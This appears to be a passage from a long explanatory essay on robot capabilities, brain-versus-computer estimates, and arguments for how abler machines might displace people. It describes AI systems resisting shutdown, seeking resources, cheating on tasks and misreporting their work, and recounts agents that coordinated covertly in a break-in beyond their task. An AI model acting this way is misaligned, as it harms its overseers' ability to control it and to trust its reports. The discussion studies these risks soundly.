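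*ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark published in November, gives each control program 100 attempts at a task. Five of the programs grasped an unfamiliar mallet between 79% and 95% of the time. When the task was to place a tea box in a skillet, the best of the five succeeded 26% of the time, one succeeded 2% of the time, and the other three never succeeded.

Another approach uses a general language model to direct the robot. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), also from November, reports that a system called AMP1, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, completed 82.8% of RoboLab-120, a set of 120 handling tasks described in ordinary language. The figure comes from AMP1's developers, who compare it with a rival system that used the same model and completed 25.3% of a 30-task subset. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but a gap that wide suggests that much depends on the software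 connecting the model to the robot. Software can improve much faster than motors and hands, so Narayanan's warning about false comfort deserves some weight.

A success rate is also a poor measure of how long a robot can work before someone has to help it. *Habilis-$\beta$* (2026) proposes measuring this directly by having a robot repeat a job and counting each time a person must step in, but its typical run lasts one hour. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) warns that short trials rarely reveal how much maintenance a robot needs, and recommends logging problems such as missed docking and dropped network connections. Independent figures for the hours between failures are scarce, and for humanoids at work they may not exist.

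Safety engineers can usually make an industrial arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto someone. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), researchers cut a humanoid's communications in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. The result is encouraging, but twelve trials are very few, and the researchers could not yet calculate the overall probability of a dangerous failure per hour, a standard figure for other industrial machinery.

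The companies that make humanoids report much better results, mostly for one repeated job in a place prepared for it. In one of the longer trials, a humanoid from the American company Figure worked for eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, it put in more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It did only this job, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with problems.

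Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used a humanoid robot to load nuts into a machine in its car factory. Xiaomi reported that the robot's success rate rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% four months later, compared with about 99% for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that at one cycle every 76 seconds, or about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift, the robot would fail almost eight times and a person fewer than four. Xiaomi has not disclosed how often someone had to intervene or how long each failure took to fix.

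AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, claims a 99.99% success rate for a group of its robots that inspected and moved goods in a factory. The robots worked for more than 64 hours during a six-day run and completed over 60,000 tasks, so that rate would mean about six failures. AgiBot streamed the run live, which makes the claim easier to check than most, but it also chose the factory and the tasks.

Homes are much harder for robots than factories because no two are alike. In September 2026 Figure announced that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) adds that a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%. If these figures are accurate, the progress is real, but a household would still have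 to finish or redo nearly half the jobs. In October Figure's chief executive said that one of its robots had walked on a treadmill for nine days. It covered about 560 kilometres at a slow 2.6 kilometres an hour, and the video described in Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) shows a power cable attached to it.

Humanoids are also still few. Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that actual sales in the previous year did not exceed 12,000. The French carmaker Renault alone runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots, but it planned to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later. A humanoid may soon replace a worker who loads the same part all day, but it is nowhere near replacing the person who repairs the humanoid.

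### Which of Moravec's forecasts held

Moravec was right about computing power after several revisions to his forecast. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in 1974 he thought a national effort like the Apollo programme could match the brain's power in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to do it by 2020 or 2030, and put the requirement at ten trillion operations a second. Gwern, a writer on AI, calls his forecast of the falling cost "remarkably accurate", but that doesn't settle whether ten trillion operations a second equals a brain's power.

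The robots came much later than Moravec expected. In 1991 he scheduled the first "universal robots" for 2000 to 2010. They would climb stairs, handle most objects, start in factories and eventually move into some homes. Companies were still piloting such robots in 2026. His predictions about methods were more accurate. He expected robots of the 2010s to learn from reward and punishment, and those of the 2020s to rehearse tasks in simulation. Researchers now use both techniques. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) guessed that his time scale was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". He was right about the short run, but the long run remains open because he put full replacement in every essential task at 2050 or later.

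Moravec was most wrong about how machines would become intelligent. He expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics, as machines that had to see and move gradually acquired the abilities of reptiles, then monkeys, then people. Instead, language models learned a good deal of common sense from text without having bodies, and engineers are now connecting them to robots. These models are neural networks, which he listed in 1991 among the well-publicised fads of the previous decade.

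## Computers and brains compared, 1998 to 2026

Moravec's forecasts depended on how much computing power a brain has, which nobody can measure directly. If a brain had far more than any affordable computer, machines could not take over most mental work, let alone control of society. He and later researchers tried to infer the brain's computing power from what biologists know about nerve cells and what engineers know about programs that do similar jobs.

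### How much computing power would match a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. He started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs already did some of the same work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals about edges or movement in its own patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina handles about ten images a second and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second (a million detections × 100 instructions × ten images). He multiplied this by 100,000 because the whole brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

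That last multiplication is the weakest step. Moravec scaled up by volume. The retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, by his paper's figures, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000 and made his estimate for the brain a hundred times smaller.

He checked the result against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because nobody had measured what share of a brain goes into chess, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

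Moravec expected computers of this power to become cheap enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s. He thought such machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do only a few trillion instructions a second and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reworked the problem for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He counted floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers in a format like scientific notation. He asked a more careful question than Moravec had, which was how many of these operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. A better design might need fewer.

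The method he trusted most counts the signals between neurons:

1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another.
2. Each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, on the estimates he found most plausible.
3. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals therefore cross synapses every second.
4. A computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal.
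5. The total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

This range could still be wrong, even though its top is 10,000 times its bottom. Carlsmith assumed that it also leaves enough room for learning and that the brain's slower chemical signals would add little, but not all of the experts he consulted agreed.

Carlsmith's other methods gave a wider spread. He objected that Moravec had treated the retina as only a detector of edges and movement, when it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Scaling up neural networks that predict the retina's signals more fully gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations a second for the whole brain. Scaling up a program that classifies photographs gives roughly 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, though Carlsmith called some of his inputs to that calculation "very made-up".

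He also used physics to estimate an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do only about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. This limit might not apply to the way the brain computes, but he thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more operations than that.

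Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough computing power to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. A V100, a specialised chip that cost about $10,000 at the time, can do up to 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them would reach his central figure. Moravec's estimate lies within Carlsmith's main range.

By 2020 the hardware was probably sufficient, but nobody had built a machine with all of a person's mental abilities. Carlsmith explains that someone also has to create the software, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it once. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games of Go. A shortage of computing power is therefore no longer a good reason to think that machines cannot match people, but these estimates do not show when they will.

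Copying a particular brain would be much harder than matching what brains can do. Kaj Sotala, writing about the advantages of digital minds, cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that an "upload", a digital copy of someone's brain, would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second.

### Bostrom's list of digital advantages

A machine that matched a human brain would threaten humanity's position only if it could go on to surpass the brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed ten reasons to think it could, five about hardware and five about software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list.

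Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, compared with 300 million metres a second for light. At that speed, a nerve signal takes about 0.8 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, and light travels 250 kilometres in the same time. Computers lose some of this advantage because light travels about a third slower in glass fibre and every switch on the route adds a delay.

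Faster signals also allow a larger mind. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart at the speed of nerves, but 1,500 kilometres apart at the speed of light. Bostrom compared the largest such machine to a dwarf planet. A brain is also limited by the size of the skull and the energy its owner gets from food, whereas a company can fill a warehouse with chips and connect it to another. Size alone doesn't make a mind more capable, though. Sperm whales, for example, have brains about five times as large as people's.

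Machines could also have much better memories. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, so they must work through complicated relationships piece by piece. Bostrom cited an estimate that an adult's long-term memory stores about a billion bits, much less than a cheap smartphone. Moravec had earlier arrived at nearly a million times as much by allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. His figure measures what the synapses could hold, while the lower one is closer to what people take in over a lifetime. On either estimate, engineers can expand a computer's memory but not a person's.

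The last hardware advantage is reliability. Neurons are noisier than transistors, so the brain needs many of them to encode one piece of information reliably. Brains also tire after a few hours and decay after several decades. Some chips fail on most days in a very large data centre, but technicians can replace them and restart the work from a saved copy.

Bostrom expected software to be much easier to edit than a living brain. An experimenter could add neurons to one region of a digital brain and see what happened, which would be very difficult in a living one. Software would also be easier to copy. A person is born helpless and remembers nothing their parents learned, but a copied program has all the abilities of the original at once. Moravec had noticed this in 1998, when speech-recognition software took months or years to train but every customer's copy was "born" fully educated.

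Bostrom thought that copies with the same goal would avoid many of the quarrels that waste effort in human organisations. They could also share memories. A billion copies might synchronise every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned since the last time. A machine could also have specialised modules for subjects such as engineering, just as people have dedicated brain circuits for vision.

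Copying matters more to replacement than the other advantages because it works even for a machine that is no smarter than a person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system trained only to imitate people might surpass human capabilities by making copies of itself. But a thousand identical engineers would make identical mistakes, and some would duplicate each other's work. Copying is therefore a good reason to expect a large machine workforce, but a weaker reason to expect discoveries that no person could make.

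### Why clock speed misleads

Neurons are slow, but enormous numbers of them work at the same time, so a computer whose parts switch ten million times faster does not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. As Bostrom pointed out, anything a brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. People can still recognise a friend's face in that time because each step uses so many neurons at once.

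By Carlsmith's figures, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses every second. A single processor might run at 2 × 10⁹ cycles a second and do one operation per cycle. The brain would then handle between 5,000 and 500,000 times as many events a second as the processor, even though each neuron is much slower. A signal and an operation are not the same thing, but comparing brains and processors only by the speed of their parts is clearly wrong.

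Extra neurons help much less when each step depends on the result of the one before, as in long division. Moravec estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 100 trillion instructions a second in tasks such as seeing, but that a person following a general program step by step manages less than one. Machines have their greatest advantage in this step-by-step work.

Each modern AI chip combines the two approaches, with thousands of fast-switching arithmetic units running in parallel. Language models get only part of the benefit because they normally write one word or word fragment at a time, and each one requires a calculation through much or all of the model. A chatbot typically writes tens of words a second, sometimes hundreds, while a person speaks two or three, so its advantage is large but far smaller than ten million to one.

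### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, thinks the ability to share knowledge gives digital systems a decisive advantage. He long believed that computer models were less powerful than brains, but changed his mind shortly before he left Google in May 2023. In the abstract of his talk that autumn, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), he explained the difference by distinguishing two kinds of computation.

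Engineers use a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing to make every digital chip behave the same way. A trained neural network is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which set the strengths of its connections. Hinton calls this kind of model immortal because the same weights give the same model on any suitable computer, so the model survives when a computer breaks.

The alternative is to let a system learn to exploit the quirks of one piece of hardware, as a brain does. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the weights are useless on any other hardware and are lost when the original dies. It can run on very little power because its components don't all have to behave identically. A younger system can learn from an older one only by imitating what it does, which is roughly how teaching works, and Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

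"Immortal" is a slight exaggeration. A model lasts only as long as someone keeps the file and can get electricity and chips, which depend on a long industrial chain that machines cannot yet run without people. Hinton accepted the point about electricity. In a 2023 talk reported in Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he suggested that digital intelligence might keep people around for a while to run the power stations.

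Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn because their weights correspond one to one. Suppose two copies start with a weight of 0.50. Training on different documents would raise the weight by 0.04 in the first copy and lower it by 0.02 in the second. These changes average to a rise of 0.01, so both copies move to 0.51. The same is done for every other weight, and each copy ends up with something from both sets of documents. Thousands of copies can do this at once, and Hinton uses this to explain why a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Averaging works only if the copies start from the same weights and combine their changes often.

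People can't share what they know by averaging connection weights, as copies of a digital neural network can. A blog post, *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, puts human communication at about 39 to 60 bits a second. In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a podcast extract on CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. At the blog post's rates, a person talking without a break would need about 530 to 810 years to convey a trillion bits.

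The comparison understates how much speech can convey, however. A trillion bits of weight changes are mostly tiny adjustments, many of them redundant, while a short sentence can tell a lot to someone who already knows the subject. "The bridge is closed" takes a second or two to say and can save a driver an hour. People can also write, and a book can teach millions of readers after its author has died. Still, nobody becomes a surgeon by reading a book, and copying is most valuable for skills that are slow to teach.

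Recent work on analog computers, which calculate with continuous physical quantities such as voltages, supports Hinton's claim that low power and easy copying are hard to combine. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reports that moving a network trained in software onto analog hardware involves some loss, and that the weights may then drift over time. Converting signals back into digital form can take more energy than the analog calculation. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. Analog hardware is badly suited to it because small differences between components make that calculation inaccurate.

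The same review describes a way around this problem, in which the network settles into two different states and each weight changes according to voltages measured at its own component. If such methods work at scale, analog machines could learn using little electricity, but their knowledge would still be hard to copy. A company would have to choose between saving electricity and being able to run a million identical AI workers.

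Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably much better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. His argument supports the first claim fairly well. The second needs further argument, because a system can hold a huge amount of knowledge and still plan badly or fail to notice that it is wrong.

### What brains still do better

A brain runs on about 20 watts, but how efficient that makes it depends on how much computing it does. Ten V100 chips, enough for Carlsmith's central estimate, draw up to about 3,000 watts, or 150 times as much as a brain. At the bottom of his main range, a tenth of one chip would be enough, and the brain's advantage almost disappears. At the top, the chips needed would draw about 15,000 times as much power as a brain. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the gap has been closing, but TMTPost, a technology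 news site, reports that Hinton still considers energy use an advantage of biology.

Brains also learn from far fewer examples. By the age of thirteen a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. The child also learns from sight, touch and people who answer questions, and evolution has prepared the brain for learning. But evolution can't have stored much of the knowledge in advance. As Moravec noted, the human genome contains only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections among 100 billion neurons.

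Hinton considers machines better learners because they pack more knowledge into each connection, which is compatible with brains getting more out of each example. Digital Scholarship quotes an interview in which he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain, yet knew far more than a person. Those figures describe older models. Someone who lives to 70 has only about 2.2 billion seconds in which to fill 100 trillion connections, whereas a language model has fewer connections and much more experience to learn from.

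Needing a lot of data matters less where data are easy to generate. A program can write code, run it and learn from whether it worked, millions of times a day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have relied on this method for recent progress in mathematics and coding. It adds that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In biology, where an experiment may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, progress might have to depend on slower and noisier feedback. A learner that needed only a few examples would be much more useful there.

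Brains also keep learning while they work. A new employee remembers mistakes and by the end of the year is doing the job differently. The weights of a language model normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use what a customer writes in the current conversation, and many products save notes for later ones, but this is more like keeping a diary than acquiring a skill. The developer can train the model further on new material, but it may then lose some older abilities unless the training also includes old material.

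Hinton remarked in 2023 that whenever one copy learns something, all the others know it. This is true only during training. If a customer explains her filing system to a chatbot, the copy talking to someone else a second later has no access to that information.

### One data centre and 47 million brains

If a very large AI data centre draws 940 megawatts at full capacity, it uses as much power as about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each, roughly one for every person in Spain. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, which the data centre would use in about 13 seconds.

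The comparison indicates how much electricity such a site would use, but it doesn't show that the data centre could do the thinking of 47 million people, or even one person. It also doesn't show that brains are 47 million times more efficient, because a large data centre can train new models and answer questions from huge numbers of people at the same time. The comparison also leaves out the rest of the body, which uses several times as much energy as the brain, and the farms, homes and schools that support it.

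Energy per finished task would be a fairer measure, and the machine may sometimes use less. Suppose a server drawing 1,000 watts writes in ten seconds a report that takes a person half an hour. The server uses less than 3 watt-hours and the person's brain uses 10. If the server's report is wrong and a person has to rewrite it, no energy is saved. Training the machine also took energy, but that energy can be spread over every copy and every answer, while each person has to be educated separately.

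Chan and colleagues compared computers with workers, calculating that the computing power available to a single leading AI company in 2026 could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They assumed that AI systems reach expert level in AI research and that running them costs about as much as it does today. If only the first assumption is wrong, the company would have the equivalent of millions of workers who are not experts. This calculation is more relevant to replacement at work than the one about watts because it concerns what employers could get for their money, but the workforce it describes is hypothetical.

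### Which advantages language models have

Current language models clearly have the advantages of copying and size, and they know something about more subjects than any person could study. They also benefit from weight sharing during training, when many chips process different batches of text and combine the results. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists speed, knowledge, communication and replication among the ways AI systems can exceed people, and models already in use have each of these advantages at least in part.

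Working memory is a more mixed case. The leading models can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once, while a person can hold only four or five items in mind. But models don't always use a fact when it is needed, and they can overlook a detail in a long document that a careful reader would catch.

Reliable chips have not made AI systems reliable workers, because the hardware carries out a model's bad decisions as accurately as its good ones. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that they cannot complete some tasks at all.

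A model is easier to edit than a brain, but editing is less useful than Bostrom's description suggests. An engineer can change any weight in a model and undo the change a second later. However, usually nobody knows which of the billions of weights to change to remove one belief or fix one bad habit. Developers therefore train the model on new examples and test whether its behaviour has improved, which is more like teaching than editing.

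Copies can exchange information while they work, though mostly in the way people do. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents behind the summer 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation, but Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. Written messages were enough for them to cause serious trouble without merging their weights. The incident also suggests that harmony among copies is not always a benefit, because the agents were cooperating outside the limits of their task.

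The rest of Bostrom's list is still largely theoretical. Nobody has built a mind that thinks millions of times faster than a person, or one that spans a continent. No company runs a billion copies of a model that merge everything they learn each hour. Doing so would require the model to learn safely while it works, which people do all the time but released language models mostly do not.

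## Why abler machines might displace people, 2008 to 2026

A machine can be better than people at something without displacing them. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, yet people still play chess, hold tournaments and pay to watch them. Turing went directly from machines that outthink people to machines in control, and that step needs an argument. Writers have offered three since 2008. The first is that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to gather power. The second is that competition favours machines that look after themselves. The third is that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people, and that need may end.

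### Goals and the means to reach them

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument about goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In a talk he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that. It has a reason to acquire more computing power, even if other people need it, because that would improve its play in every future game. It also has a reason to resist being given a different goal, because it would then play less chess. These reasons follow from the robot's goal and its ability to predict what will help or hinder it, so nobody has to program them in.

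Staying switched on and acquiring resources are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other aim. Omohundro expected advanced systems of any design to have these goals unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. He also expected self-modifying systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system that found such a loop in its preferences would have a reason to fix it. It would end up with a consistent ranking of outcomes, which it would then protect.

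*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument the form that most people now use. Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goal it can have. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he is right, we can't assume that a machine intelligent enough to threaten people would be wise enough not to. But the thesis is about all possible minds, and companies will build only a few of them.

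Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. He added three intermediate goals to survival and resources: keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and getting better technology. Giving a machine a modest final goal may not prevent this. A machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them, use more resources to check that there are 32, and then keep checking as long as doing so doesn't interfere with its goals.

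He also listed exceptions, which people who repeat the thesis tend to leave out. An agent might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. It might leave inconsistencies unfixed if nobody is likely to exploit them. It might have little use for more intelligence, like the sea squirt larva, which attaches itself to a rock for life and then digests part of its own brain. And if an agent has rivals as strong as itself, taking more resources may not be worthwhile. This last exception could cover many cases, because a machine that has to deal with armies, courts and other machines has rivals from the start.

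The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), accused people who fear such machines of confusing intelligence with motivation. He argued that human intelligence comes with ambition because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, but that a machine could be intelligent without being ambitious. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), published in Scientific American. They noted that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They suggested that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never had to survive natural selection.

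Pinker, LeCun and Zador agree with Bostrom more than they seem to, since all four think that intelligence alone does not give a machine goals. The three critics infer that a clever machine won't necessarily seek power, while Bostrom infers that it may not care about people.

The usual reply to the critics is that instrumental goals don't require instincts. Omohundro pointed out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that the same reasoning applies to committees and companies. A company has no instincts, but it buys competitors and hires lawyers to stay in business. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" for this reason. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because failing to would interfere with their other goals.

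This reply refutes the claim that only evolved creatures would seek power. It does not show that machines will seek it, because an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Money helps with almost any aim, for example, so almost everyone has an instrumental reason to rob a bank. Hardly anyone does, because they would probably get caught, have other aims that conflict with robbery, or never think of it.

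The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for catastrophe rests on a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that the leading defences of that thesis, including the mathematical ones, do not establish it. Among the mathematical defences, he concentrates on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simple illustration of their idea, an agent must choose between two corridors, one leading to a single room and the other to three, and a prize is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms. The second corridor is the right choice three times out of four. Shutdown resembles the first corridor because an agent that is off can reach only one outcome, so for most possible goals the best plan is to stay on and keep options open.

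Developers, however, choose the examples and ratings on which they train a model, rather than picking its goals at random from all the possible ones. They can include examples of stopping when someone asks. The resulting model, unlike the agent in the theorem, is also not a perfect planner. A defender of the argument can rightly answer that training is imprecise and may produce goals nobody intended. But counting possible goals cannot show that these mistakes would lean towards power, so the defender needs another reason to think they would.

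*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, agrees with the theory. It cites a review that found many systems exploiting loopholes in their instructions but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking, and says this is probably because systems are not yet sophisticated enough. The paper came out in January, some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its explanation may be correct, but the lack of clear cases is not evidence for the theory just because the theory can explain it.

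### Selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, thinks that harmful behaviour could spread among machines even if none of them reasoned its way to it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for evolution by natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
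2. Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds spread faster than others.

None of these three conditions requires genes or living things. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet them all, because firms will use many different agents, developers will base new ones on old ones, and users will copy whatever works best. He also expects the most successful systems to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. A male lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't intend to spread his genes, but he leaves more descendants than a lion that is kind to all cubs.

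Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught breaking it. The second has more options and so will sometimes do better. In a hypothetical case, the two kinds start out equal in number. Firms using the law-abiding agents grow by 10% a year, firms using the others grow by 20%, and the number of agents grows with the firms. Even if no agent tries to spread and no manager prefers crime, the lawbreaking kind makes up about 70% of the total after ten years and about 93% after thirty.

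Self-preservation could spread in the same way. If one agent is easy to remove, but removing another would stop the business for a week because payroll and ordering depend on it, the business will tend to keep the second.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that people do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they consider those conditions a bare minimum that domestication also satisfies. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compared AI development to dog breeding, in which people have selected for friendliness and obedience. Evolution in the wild also works mostly through small inherited variations, whereas engineers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen, and borrow freely from rival designs.

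Competition need not reward ruthlessness either. Boudry and Friederich draw comparisons with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become very safe because crashes frighten passengers and regulators can ground a fleet. In the invented case above, if inspectors find and remove a tenth of the lawbreaking agents every year, the growth of those agents falls from 20% to 8%. The same process of selection then favours the law-abiding agents, because they spread faster.

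That result requires the inspectors to tell the two kinds apart. Hendrycks points out that a trainer who means to reward true answers actually rewards answers the trainer believes, and that an agent may spread because it appears useful even if it isn't. Dog breeders had an easier job, since a dog that bites can't conceal it for long. Even they produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because the flat faces they selected for came with restricted airways. So human selection does protect against traits that people can see and dislike, but much less against deception.

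Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a response to a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without human control. They also warn that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. The example of viruses supports this to some extent, since they have no intelligence, yet smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. Boudry thinks an ecosystem of wild AIs is further off than the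 three suggest.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long people will keep deciding which systems get copied. A company that trains a model, sells it and later withdraws it is acting as a breeder. If AI systems came to design and choose their own successors, as in Good's intelligence explosion, people might no longer have that role. Hendrycks thinks competition will push companies in that direction, but regulation could counter that pressure.

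### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even machines that obeyed their owners and never reproduced on their own could leave people without power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems have also always needed human labour and thought, which gives people influence without their trying. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

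Their economic example is coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output. If machines did the work, most customers would lose that income. The change could also reinforce itself. A student who expects machines to take over translation won't spend years learning it, and an employer won't pay to train her, so there are fewer good translators and more reason to use the machine.

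Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who badly mistreats the population risks having soldiers refuse to fire on their own relatives. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. If machines also did the policing, there would be no human officers to refuse an order.

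Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Beliefs have always needed living people to hold them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, recommend and read material could keep such a belief in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the character now persisted partly through the models themselves.

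Kulveit and colleagues worry that one obvious remedy, taxing the machines to give everyone an income, would leave people dependent on a state that did not depend on them. People would have to trust the state to keep paying. The researchers do not think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

Their argument probably overstates the importance of economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it had the oil. Laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. These examples aren't decisive, though, because Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, pay tax and staff the police, and pensioners have children who work. No country has yet tested whether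 democratic institutions would last if hardly anyone was needed for anything.

### Horses and the price of an hour's work

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines displaced for good. According to *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), by the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam arrived. Railways had replaced horses on long journeys but created more short ones, which horses still made. Then engines became able to pull carts and ploughs too, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. Workers can therefore benefit from machines for a century, as long as the machines don't take over all their work.

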